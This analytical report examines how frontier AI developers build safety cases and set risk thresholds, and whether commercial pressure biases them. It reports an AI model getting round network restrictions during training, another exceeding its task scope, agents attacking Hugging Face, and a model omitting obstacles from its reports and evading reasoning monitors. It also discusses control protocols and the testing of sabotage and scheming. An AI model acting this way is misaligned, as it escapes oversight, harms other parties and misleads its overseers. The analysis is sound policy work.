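Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at higher levels. In its 2024 sketches, it imagined a developer that wants to deploy a model at the fourth level, ASL-4. Tests can no longer rule out that this model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could sabotage the company by planting flaws in software, hiding abilities until after release or corrupting the checks on its own behaviour. The last two possibilities make ordinary testing unreliable, since the model might be undermining the tests.

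One of the sketches relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The developer identifies patterns of internal activity associated with concepts such as deception, and watches for them while the model is in use. To test this, one team deliberately builds models that misbehave and another tries to catch them. The developer never uses the patterns in training, so that training doesn't teach the model to suppress them. Anthropic compares this monitoring to control, although the monitoring also provides evidence about the model's intentions.

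The control sketch assumes the model might be hostile. The developer limits where the model can be used, has more trusted systems check its output, and tests the arrangement with adversarial exercises. This is the costly kind of argument. Anthropic lists among the sketch's limitations that restricting deployment "may result in a loss of revenue or prevent very beneficial deployments". It also worries that a developer might have to delay a release because its monitoring was not accurate enough, despite having almost no concrete evidence that the model was a threat.

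Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, leave benefits out of the safety case because they assume that somebody else has already weighed them in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's approach is not necessarily worse, since it lets readers see the commercial cost. But a developer that treats lost revenue as a weakness of an argument has a reason to choose a different one.

In the remaining sketch, the developer tests whether training gives a model any incentive to deceive. It gives the model a private space for its reasoning and adjusts the model until it deceives between 10% and 90% of the time. Then it applies the usual training, checks whether honest answers earn higher rewards, and watches whether deception becomes rarer. If it does, the developer has some grounds to trust the model as a monitor or evaluator. This trustworthiness argument covers only one simple form of training,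 and it needs separate evidence that the model was not consistently deceptive beforehand. The written reasoning also might not reflect what the model is doing.

Anthropic ran none of these experiments for the sketches. It imagined optimistic results instead, and concluded that none of the sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. It also stressed that the sketches did not commit the company to anything.

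The sketches are weak evidence against a preference for inability arguments, because Anthropic invented a model for which no inability argument was available and asked what else a developer could argue. A better test would be a real model for which the developer could make either a doubtful inability argument or an expensive control argument.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines also assume that the model is capable. OpenAI published them two months after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Indian Express groups the technical safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring. In safety-case terms, alignment training supports a trustworthiness argument, while containment and monitoring support a control argument.

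For alignment, OpenAI wants developers to stop rewarding models that complete tasks by cheating, by cleaning up the training data with AI agents and human reviewers and penalising attempts to exploit the test environment. It also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels at which this would block progress. For containment and monitoring, it wants them to strengthen the isolated environments in which models train, keep records that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically when it looks dangerous.

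According to IT之家, the senior managers responsible for a training run should also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether these measures would be enough, but thought that implementing them fully would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

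The guidelines describe what a safety case should contain, so they do not show how OpenAI would argue from mixed evidence. OpenAI later gave a reason for favouring control during training, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on security and isolated environments at that stage because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Balesni and colleagues had given much the same reason for not making trustworthiness a core argument.

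### Which gaps each group admits to

A developer could also bias a safety case by choosing which weaknesses to list. If it lists only the gaps its own laboratory hopes to fill, more of the research it already does will always seem to be the way to make the product safe.

Anthropic's list partly fits that description. Anthropic has an interpretability team, whose members informed the interpretability sketch. Most of the gaps in that sketch are questions such a team would study, such as whether the internal patterns exist in a usable form, whether they stay stable during a long task, and whether the developer has missed some of them. In the other sketches, Anthropic asks for more realistic simulations and a better understanding of how behaviour in training carries over to use.

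Outsiders also favour their own specialities, because people mostly write about the gaps they know how to study, whether or not they have a product. Apollo tests models, and its staff proposed safety cases built on tests. Four of the seven people who wrote the hacking template work at AISI, a government body, and in the template developers turn to governments for threat information and outside assessments.

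Not all of the gaps Anthropic admits make its research look good, either. It admits that staff could not inspect a suspicious conversation if the company had promised the customer privacy, and that there is no obvious rule for deciding which of its two teams has won their contest. For example, it is unclear whether the safety case succeeds if the team hunting for bad models loses one round, improves its methods and wins the rest. The details of the rules could favour either team, and under Anthropic's plan the developer would presumably write them.

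The outsiders' lists include more questions about people and completeness. Goemans and colleagues want better experiments on how much a model helps real attackers. Their template deals with attackers becoming more skilled, but they point out that a model could also make attacks more frequent or larger. They also ask how a developer could know it had identified every relevant threat, and call this perhaps the core challenge for safety cases in frontier AI. Balesni and colleagues add that a comprehensive case would probably need evidence on matters outside their paper, such as the security of the model's weights and protections for whistleblowers.

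In the hacking template, Goemans and colleagues question whether a developer would keep a promise to withdraw a model or halt its deployment, because developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. Anthropic's imaginary developer promises to withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one if the warning signs appear more than a handful of times. In the control sketch, it promises to halt deployment and publish a report if it catches the model in a seriously harmful act. In its lists of limitations, Anthropic questions whether the warning signs would be accurate, but not whether the developer would keep these promises. Dassanayake and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model could exploit the competitive pressure on a company to talk its staff out of safety procedures.

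This is the clearest sign of bias in the ten documents, but it is modest. Developers may find it natural to assume their own future good conduct, which outsiders treat as a claim that needs evidence. But Anthropic was writing about sabotage by an AI model and may have regarded the company's conduct as a separate subject. AISI also reviewed the sketches, and the published version still lacks the point. OpenAI's proposal to include safety in managers' performance reviews doesn't fit the pattern either, because it treats the motives of the company's own staff as something to manage.

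### Sketches and the arguments behind real releases

Almost all of these documents concern hypothetical models or describe how future safety cases should be argued. Nobody lost money if a sketch failed, so commercial pressure had little effect on the arguments. Developers still had reasons to publish sketches, such as getting feedback and setting research priorities, and those reasons favour writing about difficult future problems over arguments already in use.

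Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers were largely relying, explicitly or implicitly, on inability arguments for the systems of the time. This remark is the best evidence here of which arguments developers were using in practice. Anthropic described its own policy in similar terms. It ran early-warning tests on each model, and if the model did not trigger them, that result in effect served as the argument that the model was not capable enough to need the next level of precautions. In the same year, then, Anthropic published sketches without an inability argument but looked for one first in its release process, a use that a count of published sketches would leave out.

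Relying on inability arguments for released models does not make the release process biased, because inability may well have been the right argument for those models. Outsiders do not release frontier models, so there is no outside record of release decisions to compare with the developers' record. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases into its own process, but if developers publish their thinking about hypothetical models and keep the documents behind real decisions private, outsiders will not be comparing the arguments that developers used to make those decisions.

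Anthropic's pilot report comes closest to filling the gap, because it covers a real model in use. It drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to about 60 pages. Bowman reported that real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. He said that without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things", and that the traditional approach built on capability, alignment and control had proved inadequate for them.

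## What have developers done when they could no longer claim inability?

Releasing a frontier model implies an argument that it is safe, whether or not the developer writes one down. Starting in May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI said they could no longer rule out a serious danger from particular models, and both kept releasing models. An honest firm and a biased one would both change arguments at this point, so any bias should show in how strong the new argument was and whether a weak one ever stopped a release.

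| Date | Model | Developer's finding | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out that it would help novices make weapons of mass destruction | Went ahead, with filters |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Went ahead, with filters |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in hacking, as a precaution | Went ahead |
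| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in hacking | Went ahead in stages, with limits on hacking help |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not stay within the scope of its tasks | OpenAI withheld it |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research | Went ahead in two versions |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in hacking, High in biology and in AI self-improvement | Went ahead, with tighter limits on hacking help |

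Developers released all of these seven models except GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because it behaved badly, not because it was too capable.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic set a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had tested earlier models and concluded that they did not meet the threshold. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it had not established that the model met the threshold but could no longer clearly rule it out. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a bioweapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic activated its third safety level, ASL-3, on the day it released the model.

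The new argument was a control argument. Classifiers, smaller AI models that read conversations as they happen, blocked answers on a narrow set of weapons topics, and Anthropic paid outsiders who found ways around them. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data could leave the servers. About a week before the release, however, Anthropic had made the control argument easier to support by narrowing its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders.

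OpenAI took the same step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the agent as High. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flagged biological topics and passed them to a second model, which checked whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI could also ban the user's account.

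Both companies conceded more than their evidence required, which counts against the suspicion that developers keep claiming inability for as long as they can. But they gave up little by conceding, because both had their new safeguards ready by the release date.

Neither company gave up the inability argument entirely. Each argued that its safeguards dealt with the threshold the model might have crossed, and that the model fell short of the next one. Anthropic was still arguing this way in November 2026, when it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model for difficult biological planning. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier Anthropic model,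 but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody outside the company knew what score would have changed it.

### Hacking

OpenAI began preparing for the same step in hacking before any of its models required it. Coulton reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI* (2025) that in December 2025 the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk and was planning several layers of safeguards. Two months later, it treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk.

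A Critical rating places a heavier burden on OpenAI, because its *Preparedness Framework* then requires safeguards during development, even for a model the company never plans to release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might be Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A significant number of other jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. When the monitors reported a likely serious breach, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the work. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

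OpenAI then confirmed the Critical rating and began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of approved testers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, shows the shift in argument. About 50 pages cover whether Astra behaves as intended and how well people can monitor it. The assessment of dangerous capabilities, which an inability argument would depend on, starts only on page 71.

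Approved access also helps a developer make a control argument without losing as many customers. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A security professional whose requests Fable refuses can therefore remain a customer. But the developer must now also argue that the vetting keeps attackers out.

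OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, provides evidence both for and against the suspicion. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But no model could break into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI could have tried to argue inability from those 15, like the developer in the earlier example that reported only its 20 hardest challenges. Instead, it rated the model Critical and tightened the default refusals. It admitted that the stricter refusals made the model less useful than its predecessor, even for permitted security work.

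Some of the evidence for the control argument had weakened. The system card extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show that the new model initially resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted its refusals in response. The model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, but monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI released the model to paying users anyway and charged developers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. However, it restricted the version with fewer hacking refusals to a smaller group than before.

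Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical. OpenAI can still argue that a model falls short of the next threshold in biology, but it can't make that argument about hacking, where there is no higher threshold.

### AI research

Companies also worry that AI will speed up AI research itself, so that models improve faster than anyone can make them safe. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set two thresholds for this. One was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The other was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, defined as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within one year. This doubling criterion therefore predates the current argument over it. In March 2025, Anthropic separated the two into a lower and a higher threshold with different safeguards.

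The lower threshold was the first that became hard to rule out. Anthropic had used automated tests of research skill to show that its models fell short of an entry-level researcher. By Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, models scored so close to the maximum on most of these tests that the results could no longer show this. Anthropic relied instead on staff judgement, mainly a survey of 16 employees. It also wrote the report on sabotage risk that a model above the threshold would have required, so that it would not have to rely on a close judgement.

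Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy, and its assessments have since depended on the twofold criterion. The change is defensible because a company can measure how fast its models are improving, whereas it is partly a matter of opinion whether a model could replace a junior colleague. But the change also allowed Anthropic's models to improve further before meeting the criterion, since a model could probably do a junior researcher's job long before it doubled the pace of the whole field.

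Developers may already be past the point where they can claim inability. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's own index of model capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which suggests that staff impressions are a poor guide to the overall pace of progress.

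METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and concluded that it did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz objected strongly to this decision, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic's own estimates had risen from at least 1.5 times in one system card that autumn to about 1.7 times in another. Whether the threshold was crossed also depends on which models count, since METR's figure includes unreleased ones. Mowshowitz concedes that, using only public models, one could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change in pace.

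METR's estimate does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because it uses a later baseline than the 2018 to 2024 average in Anthropic's 2024 definition. But the burden of proof seems to have shifted. In 2025, Anthropic activated safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for requiring them. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not rule out a doubling either. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is above two is close to even. By the standard it used for biology, Anthropic would have treated this threshold as crossed.

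This threshold is meant as an early warning, so crossing it would not by itself have meant disaster. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised an account of where the company stood against its policy.

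By contrast, OpenAI declared that month that GPT-6.2 Astra was High in self-improvement, its threshold for AI research. It was the first such model OpenAI had released to the public, and Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting this "rather than dodging". The two companies define their thresholds differently, so both could be right. But OpenAI's declaration did not delay the release, and a company can more easily admit that a model has crossed a threshold when it can still sell the model.

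### DeepMind's inability argument, reworked

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) tried to reuse Google DeepMind's 2025 scheming safety case for an invented customer, RobotCorp, which makes robots to work alongside people. They asked whether RobotCorp could safely let a coding agent built on DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 write the robots' software. Four people worked on the problem for 12 weeks, some as safety experts and some as the executive who must decide.

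DeepMind had argued that scheming could not lead to severe harm inside Google, where it could assume that staff and systems were watching the model. That case did not transfer to customers, who buy the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues therefore think the supposed inability case was arguably a control case all along. DeepMind had also not defined severe harm. An earlier review led by Barrett took it to mean more than $1 billion of damage, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million.

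The team then added controls, such as monitoring the agent's code and making the robots able to withstand bad code. They kept DeepMind's argument as supporting evidence and listed 18 defeaters for the combined case. Eleven concerned the inability branch, four the controls and three the structure of the case. For example, a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, or gain stealth from tools and memory that the tested version lacked. The human scores used for comparison were noisy, and on two of five tasks the comparison gave the opposite result. DeepMind had also set the threshold at "basic situational awareness" without defining it exactly. Barrett and colleagues warn that this made it possible to design or interpret tests "towards a desired conclusion".

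The team found "a strong case for removing" the inability branch and plan to drop it from the next version. But they did not show that the controls work, because they had not yet gathered the evidence. Two serious defeaters to the control argument also remained unresolved: the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond, and one weakness might defeat several controls at once. The team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence, which a developer with a release date has less freedom to do.

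Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to fail for the most capable models. They would like developers to give customers a safety case showing that the model is safe in any setting because it is well aligned, but they know of no such case. Until one exists, each customer has to build its own control argument. DeepMind's example suggests that a developer's reassurance may depend on precautions that only the developer has.

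### Rules that changed as models reached them

When a developer can no longer make a safety argument, it can also change what it has committed to do in that case. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead committed to making a strong argument, in regular risk reports, that it had the risks under control. No finding in a risk report automatically blocks a release, and Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument unless an outsider gets a say.

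This is the best evidence in the sequence for the suspicion. Under the old policy, a failed control argument should have stopped the company, but under the new one it may only lead to an unfavourable report. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the pledge in the same month it reported that its research tests had saturated.

However, Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy at Anthropic, said he had pushed for the change since February 2025, three months before Opus 4 came out, so it was not a last-minute reaction to those results. Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it is about competition, and even someone who fully accepts it has to conclude that rivals now influence how much safety evidence Anthropic needs before it goes ahead.

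OpenAI is rewriting its rules as well. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company announced this in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. OpenAI described the changes as a tightening, with safeguards earlier in development and tougher ones for the later stages of training. Updating old rules is sensible, but when a company revises a threshold as its models reach it, people will always ask whether it would have done so otherwise.

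### Did incidents cause the restraint?

OpenAI's pauses are the strongest evidence against the suspicion, because OpenAI gave up research time and computing to make them. But they came after things had already gone wrong. The August pause followed both the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, so it is impossible to tell how much OpenAI would have done because of the threshold alone.

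A model in training caused the next halt when, on 20 September, it exploited a misconfigured internet setting to get around its network restrictions and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Eight days after that incident, news emerged that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned in October. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had examined the evidence for a trustworthiness argument, found it inadequate and given up a product launch. But it also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because an agent that exceeds its instructions could damage customers' systems. The decision is therefore better evidence that OpenAI will withhold a model that might harm its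 customers than that it will withhold one that mainly endangers other people.

Political pressure was growing at the same time. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. California also sued OpenAI. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. Both pauses began before the accord and the lawsuit, so neither event can have directly caused them, although OpenAI may have expected such pressure.

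Incidents and pressure explain the pauses better than they explain the precautionary ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models precautionary ratings for biology in 2025, and OpenAI did the same for hacking in February 2026, months before the Hugging Face attack. In those cases, their own thresholds were enough to make them change their arguments and add safeguards. But OpenAI stopped training only after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

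OpenAI has since tried to make such restraint routine. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life. The reviews emphasise containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misbehaviour at scale after release. The company's board helps oversee the process. OpenAI concedes that the new safety cases will slow its releases, as IT之家 reported.

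Some safeguards now operate automatically. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks every job. OpenAI requires each research job that uses AI agents to have an approved safety case. A large laboratory runs so many jobs that one approved case presumably has to cover many of them, and staff could come to treat approval as a formality.

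OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day it published this account, about seven weeks after the news that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. On most alignment tests, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI had therefore roughly returned to a standard it had accepted before, with a more capable model that was better at recognising tests.

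## Do developers define threats and thresholds to suit their products?

If a developer leaves a harm out of its safety framework, its models can't cross a threshold for that harm, and the developer never has to build a filter or delay a release because of it. One way to look for omissions that suit developers is to compare their lists of harms with a list that no developer controlled.

The European Union has such a list. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect public health, public security or society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can show that it complies. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological,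 radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the Code's examples range from loss of privacy to concentration of power.

### Five developers and the EU's four risks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 developers as they stood in December 2025. The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic's older policy come from that survey. The table also includes later documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

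| Document | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under research | Yes | Partly, through AI self-improvement | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named, but with no published levels |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 (as of December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Partly, through automated AI research | No |
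| Anthropic, first risk report under version 3.0 (2026) | Chemical and biological | No section | Sabotage and automated AI research | No section |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misalignment | Yes |
| Meta (as of December 2025) | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No |
| xAI (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named, but with no section on addressing it |

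Manipulation is the biggest gap. Of the 12 developers in METR's survey, only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA listed it. DeepMind sells the same kind of general-purpose chatbot as OpenAI and Anthropic, so selling that product doesn't require a developer to leave manipulation out.

But one of the threats that METR found developers covered most often, automated AI research, is not a separate item in the EU's list of four risks. A company that wanted the shortest possible list would be unlikely to include a threat that its own engineers are working towards.

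The law seems to have changed some developers' lists of threats. In December, xAI (2025) published a framework to comply with a California law whose definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, and the framework didn't cover manipulation either. Six months later, xAI (2026) announced that "early analysis" had established four primary risk domains. These are the same four the EU lists, and xAI credits the Code in a footnote. The company then explains how it addresses CBRN threats, loss of control and hacking, but not how it addresses manipulation.

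Legal definitions also affect how large a harm has to be before it counts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counted a harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators included incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, figures that also appear in the California law. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the definition in the regulatory framework but could be too small for the Preparedness Framework.

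### How OpenAI dropped persuasion, and how it came back

OpenAI used to track persuasion. The four categories in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework were cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, each with a scale from low to critical.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. It said that it already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, trained its models accordingly and investigated misuse such as covert influence campaigns. It also restricted using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI argued that many of the remaining problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for labelling AI-generated content. It also said that persuasion did not fit its new criteria for those categories.

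Under these five criteria, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not apply them one by one to persuasion, but it pointed to its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, injuries and financial losses. Stealing an election with a model's help would not meet that definition unless it also led to mass casualties or enormous economic losses.

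OpenAI defended the high bar as a way to give the worst risks the attention they deserve, but it did not apply the same strictness to every indirect harm. In the same revision, it made AI self-improvement a category of its own, on the grounds that a rapid acceleration in capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Any deaths from faster research would also be indirect. Self-improvement is arguably different because it might weaken people's control over AI, but a very persuasive model might also weaken that control by influencing its overseers.

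Outsiders noticed the change at once. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, its label for risks it wanted to study further before tracking them. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its own rules on model development and use.

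Regulators did take up manipulation, and it returned to OpenAI's frameworks in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices matched the California law and the EU Code, while the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach. The new framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.

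The return was only partial. OpenAI published three levels of capability, with examples of each, for hacking, CBRN threats and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the risk area was so new, although its own beta framework had graded persuasion from low to critical. It also said that monitoring after release might deal with manipulation better than tests beforehand.

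This is hard to reconcile with the Code. Under Samwald and colleagues' text, a company must define measurable levels for every systemic risk it identifies, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It may use other criteria where levels are unsuitable, but not for the four risks on the mandatory list. OpenAI may still have complied, because the Code lets companies publish a summary and send the full framework to regulators. OpenAI's public text even mentions a manipulation "risk tier" without describing it. Readers outside the EU's AI Office can't tell whether any level of persuasive ability would stop a release.

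### What researchers can now measure about persuasion

A month after OpenAI called the field too new, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. Several of the researchers work at AISI or the University of Oxford. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

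The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, averaged about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, while AI moved it about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

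AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. A developer could remove the advantage over experts by making its chatbot slow and terse, but no company selling a chatbot wants to do that.

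Developers have a commercial reason not to set a threshold for persuasion. A filter for bioweapons can block a narrow set of topics without most customers ever noticing, but persuasive ability is much harder to separate from clear explanation and broad factual knowledge, which customers pay for. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped its persuasion category for this reason, and its restrictions on political campaigning presumably cost it some business.

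The experiments do not show that OpenAI was wrong by its own definition. Moving someone's view of a policy by 13 points is far less severe than causing thousands of deaths. The AI also persuaded people by giving them information, which is not necessarily manipulation. An influence operation may involve thousands of accounts, a pattern that a company can see only once its model is in use.

Still, the results weaken the claim that tests before release are of little use. Researchers can compare a model with skilled people on the same task, much as they do for hacking, and set a threshold in the same units. The tested systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and only Google's framework covered manipulation by the end of 2025.

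### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A developer can also include a harm but choose a threshold that its products will easily meet, or that has little to do with the harm. In August 2025, xAI (2025) set a numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model. It would release only systems with a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

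A model that lied in 49% of these tests would therefore pass. xAI set a much stricter limit for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, allowing its models to answer fewer than one in 20. The two tests measure different things, so the limits needn't match, but xAI did not explain why a rate of almost 50% was acceptable.

The choice of test matters more than the threshold. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the blogger ailabwatch argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model might tell the truth throughout the test and still copy itself to another server given the chance. In safety-case terms, xAI was using MASK as a proxy for trustworthiness but gave little reason to think it was a good one.

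A week after publishing this lenient limit, xAI announced a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that exceeded it. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Although the model had failed the company's own test of trustworthiness, xAI released it on an inability argument, saying that it had weaker dangerous capabilities than the company's existing model, Grok 4, and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

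That argument may have been sound, since a weaker model probably adds little risk. But xAI's other reason was odd, because a programming agent acts on real computer systems, where a loss of control could do the most damage. If xAI thought MASK mattered only for general assistants, it could have written that into the limit a week earlier.

In its December version, xAI kept the limit of one in two. By June 2026, the company had removed both MASK and the limit without setting another number, though its list of risks had grown longer. xAI now promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't publish any tiers, and it bases its final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. This makes its commitments harder to check. Anyone who saw the score could tell that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed under the 2025 wording, but a similar model would now pass if xAI judged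 that it should.

Other developers have the same problem to some degree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. DeepMind's scheming case also left "severe harm" undefined.

### Meta's word "uniquely"

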